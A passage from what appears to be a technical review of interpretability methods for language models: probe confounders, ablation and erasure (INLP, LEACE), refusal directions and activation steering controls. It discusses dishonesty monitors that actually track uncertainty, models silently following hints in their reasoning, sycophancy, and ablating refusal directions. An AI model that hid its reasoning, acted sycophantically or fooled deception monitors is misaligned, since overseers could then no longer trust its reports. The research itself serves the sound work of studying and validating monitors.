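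The training data caused most of the problem. People use the first person about equally often in positive and negative Amazon reviews, but probes learned to respond to it when Klein sampled the training data so that first-person writing correlated with negative sentiment. When the two labels matched only half the time, the average shift fell to within 0.08 of zero in the biographies and both Amazon settings. In a simulation with perpendicular u and v, labels that matched 90% of the time gave a sensitivity of about 0.75, close to the 0.8 that the formula above implies for a difference in means.

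Some problems remained in the restaurant reviews even with a crossed design. In Qwen, near-best probes still had a sensitivity of 0.02 to 0.28. Klein held one opinion fixed while computing the direction for the other, but the service and food directions still had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, so a difference in means for service also responds to food.

Removing the food direction before fitting the probe helped. Klein added such probes to the pool and picked the one that did best on the conflicting examples in a development set. For a 90% match, this lowered average sensitivity to food from 0.69 to 0.34 in Qwen and from 0.41 to 0.11 in Gemma. Average sensitivity to gender fell from 0.22 to 0.03 in Qwen and from 0.24 to 0.02 in Gemma. Average AUROC fell by at most 0.007. But this method needs labels for the confounder, so someone has to suspect it in advance.

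The two judges often disagreed about the edits, and two other language models rated 12 to 22% of the accepted negation edits as wrong, for instance because an edit changed the strength of the opinion. But the probes ranked similarly under every filter, so bad edits are unlikely to explain the main result.

### What control tasks leave untested

A more familiar check on probes uses random labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang worried that a probe for parts of speech might simply memorise which words are verbs. They proposed giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "walk" might count as a noun wherever it appears, and training a second probe on these tags. Then

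selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In one study, linear probes were more selective for parts of speech than small neural network probes with similar accuracy. This suggests that some of the neural network probes' accuracy came from their own capacity to learn rather than from what the probed model represented.

Low selectivity is hard to interpret. A probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) got 74% of the random tags right, only 20 percentage points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the study, although another test had suggested the opposite. Each random tag depends only on the word's identity, which a language model obviously represents. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal probe for such a task is a memoriser.

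Properties of whole prompts, such as refusal, usually have no equivalent of a repeated word for a probe to memorise. A probe trained on shuffled labels therefore gets about 50% accuracy on new prompts, and selectivity is accuracy minus 50%. Comparing against shuffled labels can then reveal overfitting or a leak between training and test data, but little else.

High selectivity may be weaker evidence that a representation encodes the target property than Barez and colleagues suggest. The dishonesty probe that actually detects uncertainty was right 90% of the time in its original test. Its selectivity, the gap between its accuracy on the real labels and on random ones, would be about 40 percentage points, so the control task would not reveal the problem. The control task tests whether a probe has found something, but two probes that have found the same thing can both pass.

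A control task can be more useful when it targets a specific confounder. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeds more often at early positions, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The actual probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The same method would work for dishonesty if the honesty labels were shuffled separately among the sure and the unsure answers.

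### Separate scores, shared effects

Even probes that pass all of these tests may not correspond to separate controls over the model's behaviour. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with 382,459 generated sentences, each labelled for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and topic. They controlled how strongly two of these concepts were correlated, then checked whether different methods still isolated them in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

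Probes isolated the concepts best, by a wide margin over sparse autoencoders, until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.9. The probes' scores were stable up to a correlation of 0.5 and got worse after that. The best autoencoders were one trained on differences between pairs of activations and one that keeps only the few strongest features. Most autoencoder features responded to a single concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten of them.

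By these measures, the features looked well separated, so Mueller and colleagues expected that steering one would change only its own concept. They took the autoencoder feature that correlated most with each concept, set it to five times its maximum activation and used probes at the last layer to see which concepts changed. Their selectivity score for steering is

selectivity = change in the target concept / total change in the other concepts

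The average score was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model, the autoencoder and the correlation in its training data. The denominator sums the changes in seven to nine values of the other concepts (such as "past tense" or "science"). A score of 0.25 therefore means that each of these changed about half as much as the target on average, and a score of 0.84 means about 15% as much. Some individual features scored much higher than average.

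Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00. This does not show that the features are independent. Suppose one feature raises positive sentiment by 2 and the science topic by 1, while another raises science by 2 and positive sentiment by 1. If steering both raises each concept by 3, the effects add up perfectly even though each feature affects both concepts.

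The experiment used small models and simple sentences, and it steered autoencoder features rather than the probes that had isolated the concepts best. The feature that best detects a concept may be a poor choice for controlling it, which could explain some of the side effects.

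## What does removing one direction show about the other?

To test whether a model uses the information that a probe decodes, researchers remove that information while the model runs and see what changes. The same method can test whether two constructs are separate. For example, researchers can remove confidence, then check whether a probe can still decode refusal and whether the model still refuses. If so, refusal probably doesn't depend on confidence. This conclusion holds only if the intervention removed confidence and changed little else, and both are hard to achieve.

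### Ablating a direction may leave the information in place

Directional ablation sets the score along one direction to zero. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses an example with two coordinates to show why this may not remove the information a probe reads from that direction. Suppose a model writes the same value y into both coordinates of its activation, so x = (y, y), and a probe reads the first. After the ablation, x′ = (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. The ablation changes the model's behaviour if the later layers use the first coordinate but not if they use the second, and y remains in the activation in both cases.

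Jiang trained small models on tasks such as tracking whether a string has had an odd or even number of 1s so far. After ablating the probe's direction, Jiang fitted a new probe at the same layer. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

The two-dimensional refusal example has the same problem. In the version with the class means six times as far apart, the discriminant classified 98% of the examples correctly. If we ablate the discriminant direction, a newly fitted probe still classifies 93% correctly. If we ablate the difference in means instead, no linear probe can classify more than 50% correctly.

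Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved the general rule: linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all the classes have the same mean. Ablating the difference in means, m, makes the two means equal. Ablating the discriminant, w, usually doesn't, because w is a filter and m is the pattern. Their erasure method, also called LEACE, uses both. For two classes it reduces to

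x′ = x − [w · (x − μ) / (w · m)] m

where μ is the mean of all the activations. The filter estimates how much of the signal is present, and the formula subtracts that much of the pattern. Of all the linear edits that make the class means equal, this one changes the activations least (in mean squared distance).

Removing a direction can leave nonlinear information behind. Suppose refusals score either −1 or +1 along some axis, equally often, and answers score 0. Both classes have a mean of 0, so a linear probe can't separate them, but the square of the score separates them perfectly.

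### Amnesic probing

One use of LEACE is amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. The procedure is to check that a property is decodable, remove it, and measure how much worse the model does at its main task. As controls, removing the same number of random directions should hurt performance less, and giving the model back the property's true labels should restore most of the lost performance.

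The original version relied on iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which fits a probe, ablates its direction, fits another probe and repeats until the probes fail. This can take hundreds of projections. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared INLP with LEACE and with mean projection, which ablates the differences between class means. They used BERT, an older language model that predicted 94.1% of the words correctly before any removal:

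| Property removed | Method | Accuracy without the property | Accuracy without as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | INLP | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Grammatical relations | Mean projection | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Grammatical relations | LEACE | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed parts of speech | INLP | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Detailed parts of speech | Mean projection | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Detailed parts of speech | LEACE | 71.0% | 94.0% |

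With INLP, removing random directions hurt BERT's performance even more than removing the grammar, so the drop isn't evidence that BERT uses grammar. Mean projection and LEACE passed this control. In the second control, which restored the labels for grammatical relations, accuracy rose to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% after INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend mean projection as the first choice because it takes less compute, with LEACE as a further check if the controls raise doubts.

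Even among the better methods, the size of the effect depends on which one is used. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B, LEACE raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, and a cruder method raised it to 3.24. Random erasure left it at 0.69.

### Does the model need what a probe reads?

A company with a dishonesty monitor could erase the information that the monitor's probe reads, then check how often the model lies. If the model lies just as often as before, it probably didn't need that information to lie.

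Ablating a single direction can understate how much a model uses the information it encodes. On two of Jiang's tasks, ablating one direction reduced the models' performance by at most 4.9%. Jiang then kept erasing probe directions until no new probe beat chance or 100 directions were gone. In nine of ten combinations of task and model, this removed 78 to 98% of the accuracy above chance, while erasing random subspaces of the same size removed at most 4%. On a third task, which involved counting brackets, erasing random subspaces of 100 directions removed 31 to 64%. The layers had only 128 dimensions, so erasing almost any 100 of them would reduce accuracy.

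A probe may also depend on features that the model mostly ignores. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B into sparse autoencoder features. They ranked the features by how well they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how much they affected the model's answer. Only 11 to 14% of the top features appeared in both rankings.

Tiwari and colleagues then told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and removed some of the features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. But in one test, 86 of the 90 flips were from "True" to "False", and the model's accuracy did not improve. So these features may control the word "True" more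 than they control honesty, and the flip rate alone cannot distinguish between the two.

A necessity check can also fail because of how the probe was fitted. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that unregularised least-squares probes can decode a variable well and still fail intervention tests.

A probe that fails the check can still be a good detector, because its direction can track something that accompanies lying without causing it. The check matters more if the company wants to claim that the model uses the direction, or that removing the direction would make the model lie less.

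### Checking the other construct

Testing whether removing A has damaged B requires a probe for B that doesn't also partly detect A. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) trained separate validation probes on data in which the two properties were independent. They used phrases like "the boy with the keys", followed by a missing verb. Removing the number of "boy" is complete if the validation probe can no longer detect whether "boy" is singular, and selective if the output of the probe for the number of "keys" stays the same.

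On scales from 0 to 1, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity in BERT's last layer. A related method that switches singular to plural instead of removing number information scored 1.00 and 0.72. Canby and colleagues think removal did badly because no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. The validation probes were not trained on activations like that, so their output may mean little. *LIBERTy* (2026) similarly argues that erasure suits a medical symptom, which can be absent, but not gender or occupation.

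A model always has some level of confidence, so a confidence score of 0 doesn't necessarily mean that confidence is absent. Suppose the score is 10 when the model is sure and 8 when it isn't. Ablation sets the score to 0, which moves a sure model five times as far as the gap between sure and unsure. If the model then declines every question, it might be declining because the ablation made it extremely unsure, not because refusal needs information about confidence.

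In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that every ablation is a push of some size along the direction, and that researchers usually let the data determine the size. Setting the score to its average, 9, would be more neutral here. LEACE does something similar, because it leaves the overall mean unchanged.

### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

Suppose v and r are perpendicular unit vectors, so r · v = 0. If we ablate v, the score along r doesn't change:

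r · (x − (v · x)v) = r · x − (v · x)(r · v) = r · x

This may seem to show that the two directions are independent, but it holds only at the layer of the ablation. The next layer computes something from the altered activation, and the result can have a component along r. For example, suppose the next layer adds r multiplied by v · x whenever v · x is positive:

x_next = x + max(0, v · x) r

If v · x = 3 and r · x = 1, the score along r rises to 4 at the next layer. With v ablated, it stays at 1. Ablating v therefore removes three quarters of the later r score, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

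In real models, removing one representation can weaken another that forms in a later layer. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) reports that a representation in Llama-3.1-8B normally emerges around layer 18 during a task about months. When the researchers removed a different representation at layer 15, the layer-18 representation did not emerge there and stayed much weaker in later layers.

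Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, started with the difference-in-means direction for refusal and used optimisation to find a second, perpendicular direction that also governs refusal. They then ablated each direction while the model read harmful requests, and measured the cosine between the activations and the other direction. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either direction lowered the cosine with the other in the later layers. Ablation also shortens the activations, but this can't explain the fall, because shortening alone would raise the cosine.

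They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions r and v are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every one of them,

cos(x, r) in a normal run = cos(x, r) with v ablated

cos(x, v) in a normal run = cos(x, v) with r ablated

Removing one direction is a much better test than measuring the angle between the two, because the result includes the effects of the layers between the removal and the measurement. It still covers only one kind of intervention and the prompts tested.

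### Independent directions for a single construct

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for refusal directions that are representationally independent of the difference in means and of each other. They found several that approximately met this criterion. Each weakened refusal much more than a random vector did, although the ones they found later had smaller effects. Ablating more of these directions together weakened refusal further, with diminishing returns. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers didn't weaken refusal further, so the added effect didn't come just from removing more directions.

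Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that the directions correspond to "distinct underlying concepts". Their evidence supports distinct mechanisms but not distinct concepts, because all of the directions govern refusal and were optimised on the same target responses, which they list as a limitation. Two mechanisms can work independently and still have the same function, as a car's two brake circuits do. Directions specific to different categories of harmful request would be better candidates for separate constructs.

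The additive effects are consistent with a single decision to refuse that has three inputs. Suppose a model refuses whenever r₁ · x + r₂ · x + r₃ · x is above some threshold, and nothing earlier in the model connects the three directions. Ablating one wouldn't affect the others, and ablating all three would weaken refusal most.

*Parasite Features* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of independence that are easy to confuse. Two features of the training data, such as the gender of a subject and the number of a verb, have data-level independence if they are conceptually distinct and causally unrelated. Two directions have subspace-level independence if they don't interact in the model's computation. Representational independence is evidence only for subspace-level independence.

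Two constructs can be distinct even if removing one direction affects the other. If a model refuses because it has recognised a request as harmful, removing the harmfulness direction will weaken refusal too. If removing the refusal direction leaves the model's representation of harmfulness intact, that suggests harmfulness comes earlier in the computation.

### A side effect on truthfulness

Wollschläger and colleagues also measured what else changed when they removed refusal directions. One of their tests was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt a model to repeat common falsehoods. The others cover general knowledge (MMLU), school science (ARC-Challenge) and arithmetic (GSM8K). These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

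| Test | No ablation | Difference in means removed | Optimised direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| MMLU | 34.8 | 36.1 | 34.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.6 | 53.2 | 52.2 |
| GSM8K | 74.7 | 74.6 | 75.0 |

Removing the difference-in-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score by 8.3 points. The other scores barely changed, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. On this evidence alone, refusal and truthfulness might share a mechanism in this model.

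But removing the optimised direction lowered the score by only 4.4 points, even though it weakened refusal about as much. Almost half of the apparent overlap therefore came from the choice of estimator. A difference in means includes everything that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts on average, and some of that may affect truthfulness but not refusal. The optimisation penalised changes to the model's responses to harmless requests, so one would expect a smaller side effect. Removing the optimised direction caused a smaller drop in all seven models tested, although the difference was only 0.3 points in Qwen 2.5 3B.

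The remaining 4.4 points may reflect a real link between the constructs, or a better estimator might reduce them further. The test could also be responsible, because some TruthfulQA questions are about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where the caution that leads a model to refuse may also help it avoid a false answer. A cross-effect measured with one direction and one test is weak evidence about refusal and truthfulness in general.

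### When the behaviour survives

If removing direction A leaves the behaviour linked to direction B intact, the two may be separate, but the model may also have another way to produce that behaviour. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), steering along two directions for moral reasoning changed a model's judgments, but ablating either one had almost no selective effect. The paper attributes this to redundancy and claims only that the directions are sufficient to change the judgments, not that they are necessary.

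Other parts of the network may also compensate for a removal, an effect called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer caused another to make up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar effects for single attention heads in several models, but the repair was imperfect and noisy.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this apparent repair isn't a response to damage. They studied true-or-false judgments in four models, where one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. Many later directions act as counterweights: they normally push against those neurons, and push less when the neurons' signal is weaker. Suppose the neurons add 4 to the score for the right answer and a counterweight subtracts 1. Removing the neurons' signal also removes the counterweight's,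 so the score falls by 3 rather than 4, as though something had repaired part of the damage. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the neurons' signal, and 52 of those were counterweights.

Counterweights can hide part of A's importance. They can also make B appear to depend on A when B's only connection to A is that it normally opposes A.

### Random directions and unnatural activations

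Removing almost any direction does some damage, so the effect of ablating A needs to be compared with a control. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), ablating a random direction changed the wording of 42 out of 50 answers but left the behaviour under study in place. This is a more convincing control than an ablation that changes nothing, because it shows that the model can be disturbed without losing the behaviour.

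Random directions may still be too easy a comparison, because activations often vary little along them. Jiang therefore also ablated random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. Ablating these reduced the accuracy above chance by at most 0.4%. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) uses another control, ablating a direction extracted by the same method in a model where it had failed validation. If that changed the behaviour too, the method would probably be disturbing models in some general way.

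Removing a direction can also produce activations that the model never has on real inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often do this. These differences are harmless if they have no effect on later layers. But they may also activate pathways that are normally inactive, and the intervention can then produce the expected result through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

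Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models to see whether researchers could detect them. Their interventions replaced or shifted an activation. Measuring the altered activation's distance from natural ones didn't reliably identify which successes depended on a planted pathway, and on one task two common distance measures did worse than chance in every model. A test for unusual activity in the later layers worked much better, except when every neuron stayed within its normal range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on unusual later-layer activity. But in Qwen2.5-7B, one kind of optimised intervention relied on it in about 30% of its successes on a grammar task.

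If ablating the confidence direction weakens refusal, the experiment is worth repeating with the confidence score taken from another real prompt instead of set to zero. If refusal weakens only at zero, the effect may come from the unnatural activation rather than from a link between confidence and refusal.

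## What does steering along a direction show, and against which controls?

Ablation shows what a model does without its score along a direction, while steering raises or lowers that score by an amount the researcher chooses. If steering along the confidence direction made a model abstain from more questions but did not change its refusals of harmful requests, that would show that abstention and refusal depend on at least partly separate mechanisms in that model.

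Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, report a fairly clean case in which steering changed one behaviour much more than a related one. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as an appeal to a Stanford professor's opinion. Models often follow such hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning. They steered along the difference in mean activations between replies that mentioned the hint and replies that didn't. In Gemma-3 12B, on MMLU questions, steering raised the share of replies that mentioned the hint from 62% to 89%, but raised the share that chose the hinted answer only from 32% to 35%.

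They tried three steering strengths and checked for damage. Accuracy on these questions fell by 7 percentage points, and the share of incoherent replies rose by about 2 to 3 points across all their settings. In the smaller Gemma-3 4B, steering hardly changed how often the model mentioned the hint and didn't change how often it followed the hint. The lack of change in following doesn't show whether the two behaviors are controlled separately, because steering that fails to change its own construct will usually leave the other unchanged too.

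### Measuring the other construct

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how often steering one behaviour changes another. They studied 67 behaviours, including refusal, concision and thoroughness, in three models. They extracted a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour and kept the 47 to 52 directions that reliably changed the behaviour they were extracted for. They steered along each one at five strengths that kept the text coherent. The prompts came from six settings, from ambiguous requests to borderline harmful ones, because a side effect on refusal can't appear if no prompt gives the model a reason to refuse. Another language model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

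Between 33% and 50% of the pairs had a significant cross-effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering along random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007. The design could not detect cross-effects smaller than 0.10 to 0.12 points, so pairs with no detected cross-effect may still have one of up to about a tenth of a point.

One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in the cross-effects. Steering tended to make replies either more elaborate or more terse, and many other scores changed too. A confidence direction could therefore appear to affect refusal just by shortening replies. But about half of the significant cross-effects stayed largely the same after Ong and colleagues removed this pattern.

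A comparison also needs to steer along both directions. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, so it can't predict these cases. The raw cosine explained at most 19% of the variance in how steering along one direction affected the other's behavior, and the best alternative similarity measure explained 23%. A direction's cosine with the refusal direction did not correlate positively with its measured effect on refusal.

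A cross-effect may also come from the method used to extract the direction rather than from the construct. *SteeringSafety* (2025) compares two methods for steering Llama-3.1-8B away from one kind of hallucination. A direction from principal component analysis also reduced a second kind, while one from a difference in means made it worse.

Even a real cross-effect doesn't show that two behaviours are one construct. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained models on documents about a fictional character, Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Neither behaviour appeared after this training alone. But when they prompted the trained Qwen3.5-9B to explain science like a rubber duck, 45% of its replies to questions about friendship discouraged friendships, compared with 0% without the documents. Activation steering could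 also make the model discourage friendships. Hardly anyone would call these behaviours one construct, so the cross-effect reflects a link the model learned from its training data.

### Pushes of equal size

If a push along the refusal direction changes behaviour more than a random push of the same length, the direction may be specific to refusal, or the model may just be more sensitive to pushes along it. Researchers commonly measure how much a push disturbs the model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its next-token probabilities with and without the push. They compute it on neutral text so that the intended change in behaviour doesn't count as a side effect.

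Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, explain why matching the divergence is better than matching the length. For a small push of strength α along a unit vector v,

divergence κ ≈ ½ α² vᵀFv

change in behaviour ≈ α (g · v)

where F (the Fisher information matrix) describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to pushes in each direction, and g is the gradient of the behaviour score. Eliminating α gives

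change in behaviour ≈ √(2κ) × (g · v) / √(vᵀFv)

Suppose vᵀFv is 4 for the refusal direction and 0.04 for a random one. At the same α, steering along the refusal direction produces 100 times the divergence, so a fair comparison requires an α ten times as large for the random direction. Even then, two interventions that produce equal divergence on neutral text may produce different amounts on the test prompts.

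### The best probe is not the best steering direction

Researchers who have trained a good probe often steer with it too. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested whether this is a good choice in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They added a constant λ to every variance in the discriminant, which gives a family of directions w that runs from near the discriminant (small λ) to the difference in means, m (large λ). They measured λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

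For truthfulness, the probe had to separate true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and the steering effect was the change in the true answer's log-likelihood relative to the best false one. For sentiment, the probe separated positive from negative restaurant and business reviews, and the steering effect was the change in the odds of positive rather than negative words after "Overall, the experience was". Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same small KL divergence on 200 neutral sentences.

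Probing worked best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 for m. Steering favoured larger values of λ. The table shows the steering effect as a multiple of the effect of m:

| Concept and model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma-3-12B | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
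| Sentiment, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment, Gemma-3-12B | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

They repeated this at ten depths in each model, which gives 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions were closer to m than the best probes were, although the two ranges overlapped in four of the 59. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where λ = τ was best for both steering and probing, and steering along m pushed the model slightly towards false answers.

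The advantage of an intermediate direction over m is less certain. For sentiment, it was 27 to 56% in the main experiment, where the probe used long review extracts but the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words. When the probe and the steering prompts used the same short texts, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The gap between the best probe and the best steering direction remained in all six combinations of model and concept.

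A simple model explains most of the pattern. Suppose only the part of the push along m affects the behaviour. Then

effect of w / effect of m ≈ (strength of w / strength of m) × cosine of w and m

where each strength is the one that uses up the allowed divergence. Near the probe end, the cosine with m was 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as for m. A cosine of 0.25 and a push 1.5 times as strong would give 0.38 of the effect. Across the whole family, the predicted and measured curves correlated at 0.91 to 1.00, though the prediction was too low throughout for Gemma.

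If steering along a probe fails, the probe's construct may still affect the model's output. In Llama, steering along the difference in means had almost five times the effect of steering along the best truthfulness probe from the same labels, with the same disturbance to neutral text. Testing only the probe could have suggested that truthfulness has little effect on Llama's answers. Nguyen and colleagues also found no relationship across four kinds of hint between how well a probe detected that a reply mentioned the hint and how well steering worked.

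### Steering towards "I don't know"

Sadeghi and Becker also steered models towards abstention. They asked each model 4,000 factual questions, allowing "I don't know" as an answer, and collected its most likely answer and five random samples. The "unknown" direction was the mean activation on questions where none of the six answers was correct, minus the mean where at least one was.

They then looked at wrong answers where none of the six was correct. They called an error uncertain if at most two of the five samples repeated the model's most likely answer, and confident if at least four did. The table shows how much steering raised abstention, in percentage points:

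| Questions and push | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors, "unknown" direction | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Confident errors, "unknown" direction | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers, "unknown" direction | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The gap between uncertain and confident errors does not by itself show that the direction tracks uncertainty, because when Sadeghi and Becker steered harder along the random direction, it also affected uncertain errors much more than confident ones. Uncertain answers seem easy to change by steering in any direction. The "unknown" direction is distinctive in how many abstentions it produces for a given level of side effects.

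It is also unclear whether the direction represents missing knowledge or declining to answer, because the models had already abstained on 68 to 92% of the questions in the "no correct answer" group. Deriving a direction from wrong answers alone would help separate the two, as would measuring refusals of harmful requests under the same steering.

### Directions that steer backwards

A direction that detects a concept well can still suppress that concept when used for steering. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, looked for such directions in the outputs of single attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. They studied five concepts (corrigibility, wealth-seeking, myopia, refusal and truthfulness) in three models. For each head, they computed the difference-in-means direction and steered with it if it detected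 the concept well.

In Qwen 2.5 14B, one direction detected wealth-seeking answers with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model less likely to choose them. Torop and colleagues selected three such inverted directions for each of the 15 combinations of model and concept. They chose those with the strongest effects, so the count doesn't show how common inversion is.

The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found could behave like this. If a head's output rises when the concept is present but later layers subtract it, the output will be a good detector, and increasing it will reduce the behaviour. Torop and colleagues found that steering along inverted directions usually made good detectors in later layers respond as they do when the concept is absent. The sign of this response distinguished inverted from ordinary directions 81% of the time, before the model had generated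 any text. Torop and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause of the inversion.

Flipping the sign for heads with a negative response improved the results of a common method that steers many heads at once in 27 of 30 experiments. Inversion also occurs beyond single heads. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that steering along the ordinary difference in means pushed behaviour the wrong way at most layers on three of four tasks.

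If a researcher steers several heads together, their opposite effects could cancel out. A confidence intervention might then appear not to affect refusal, even though some heads raise it and others lower it.

### Three families of control directions

The usual control is a random direction, which is easy to beat. Luo and colleagues compared a direction against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with 320 controls from each of three families, all at about the same KL divergence:

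- **Isotropic** controls are random directions in the whole activation space.
- **Subspace** controls are random directions within the eight main components of the activations.
- **Sign-randomised** controls average the same paired differences as the tested direction, but with random sign flips, as in the permutation test by Huang and colleagues.

The direction under test changed the model's preference between answers by 4.23 on average:

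| Control family | 95th percentile of the effect | Controls at or above 4.23 | Standard deviation of the cosine with the tested direction | Controls with a cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Subspace | 3.84 | 0 | 0.34 | 8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 | 0.58 | 25% |

Four of the 320 sign-randomised controls had effects at least as strong as the tested direction's. This gives a p-value of 5/321, or 0.016, which is above the 0.01 threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. But all four had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with the tested direction, so they were close to copies of it.

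To see why this happens, write dᵢ for the difference from pair i and u for the unit vector along their mean. With random signs and n pairs, the control's component along u has a typical size of rms(dᵢ · u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square, and its total length is about rms(|dᵢ|)/√n. The typical cosine is therefore

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(|dᵢ|)

The number of pairs cancels, so collecting more pairs doesn't make the controls less aligned. Here A was 0.61, close to the measured 0.58. Luo and colleagues argue that the randomisation test can still be valid, but it partly compares the direction with versions of itself. They recommend reporting A and the controls' cosines alongside the p-value.

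*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports that its shuffled-label controls had an average effect near zero. This may be compatible with the finding above, though the two seem to differ. A shuffled direction is as likely to point against the tested direction as along it, so large individual effects can cancel out in the average.

Luo and colleagues also compared the effects of all 960 controls with their cosines with the tested direction. Isotropic directions had 26.5% of the tested direction's effect on average, so part of the apparent reduction in sycophancy came from disturbing the model in any direction. Directions with a cosine of about 0.30 had 73% of the effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.49 had 85%. If this held for other constructs, a confidence direction with a cosine of 0.30 to the refusal direction might change refusal about three-quarters as much as the refusal direction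 does. However, the result comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and the cosines also differed by type of control.

If steering along a direction works better than steering along a random one, that is evidence that the direction matters, but many other directions may work about as well. This fits with Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments, in which adding perpendicular perturbations to a steering vector hardly changed its effect on five traits in two models.

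Directions for other constructs are harder controls than random directions. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares a direction for one task with other directions of the same length. In Llama, the task direction had a normalised effect of 0.82, and the others had at most 0.09. In Qwen, the task direction had an effect of 0.54 and a random direction had 0.18, but three directions from structured comparisons had 0.61 to 0.67. If the random direction had been the only control, the Qwen task direction would have looked specific to its task.

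Some problems don't show up with any control direction. For each of 64 facts, Luo and colleagues wrote one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They tested the anti-sycophancy directions in two models and scored the answers in two ways. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering improved the score when the user was wrong, but in three of them it lowered the score when the user was right. The directions may therefore have made the models oppose the user rather than correct mistakes.

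### The "pain axis" and its controls

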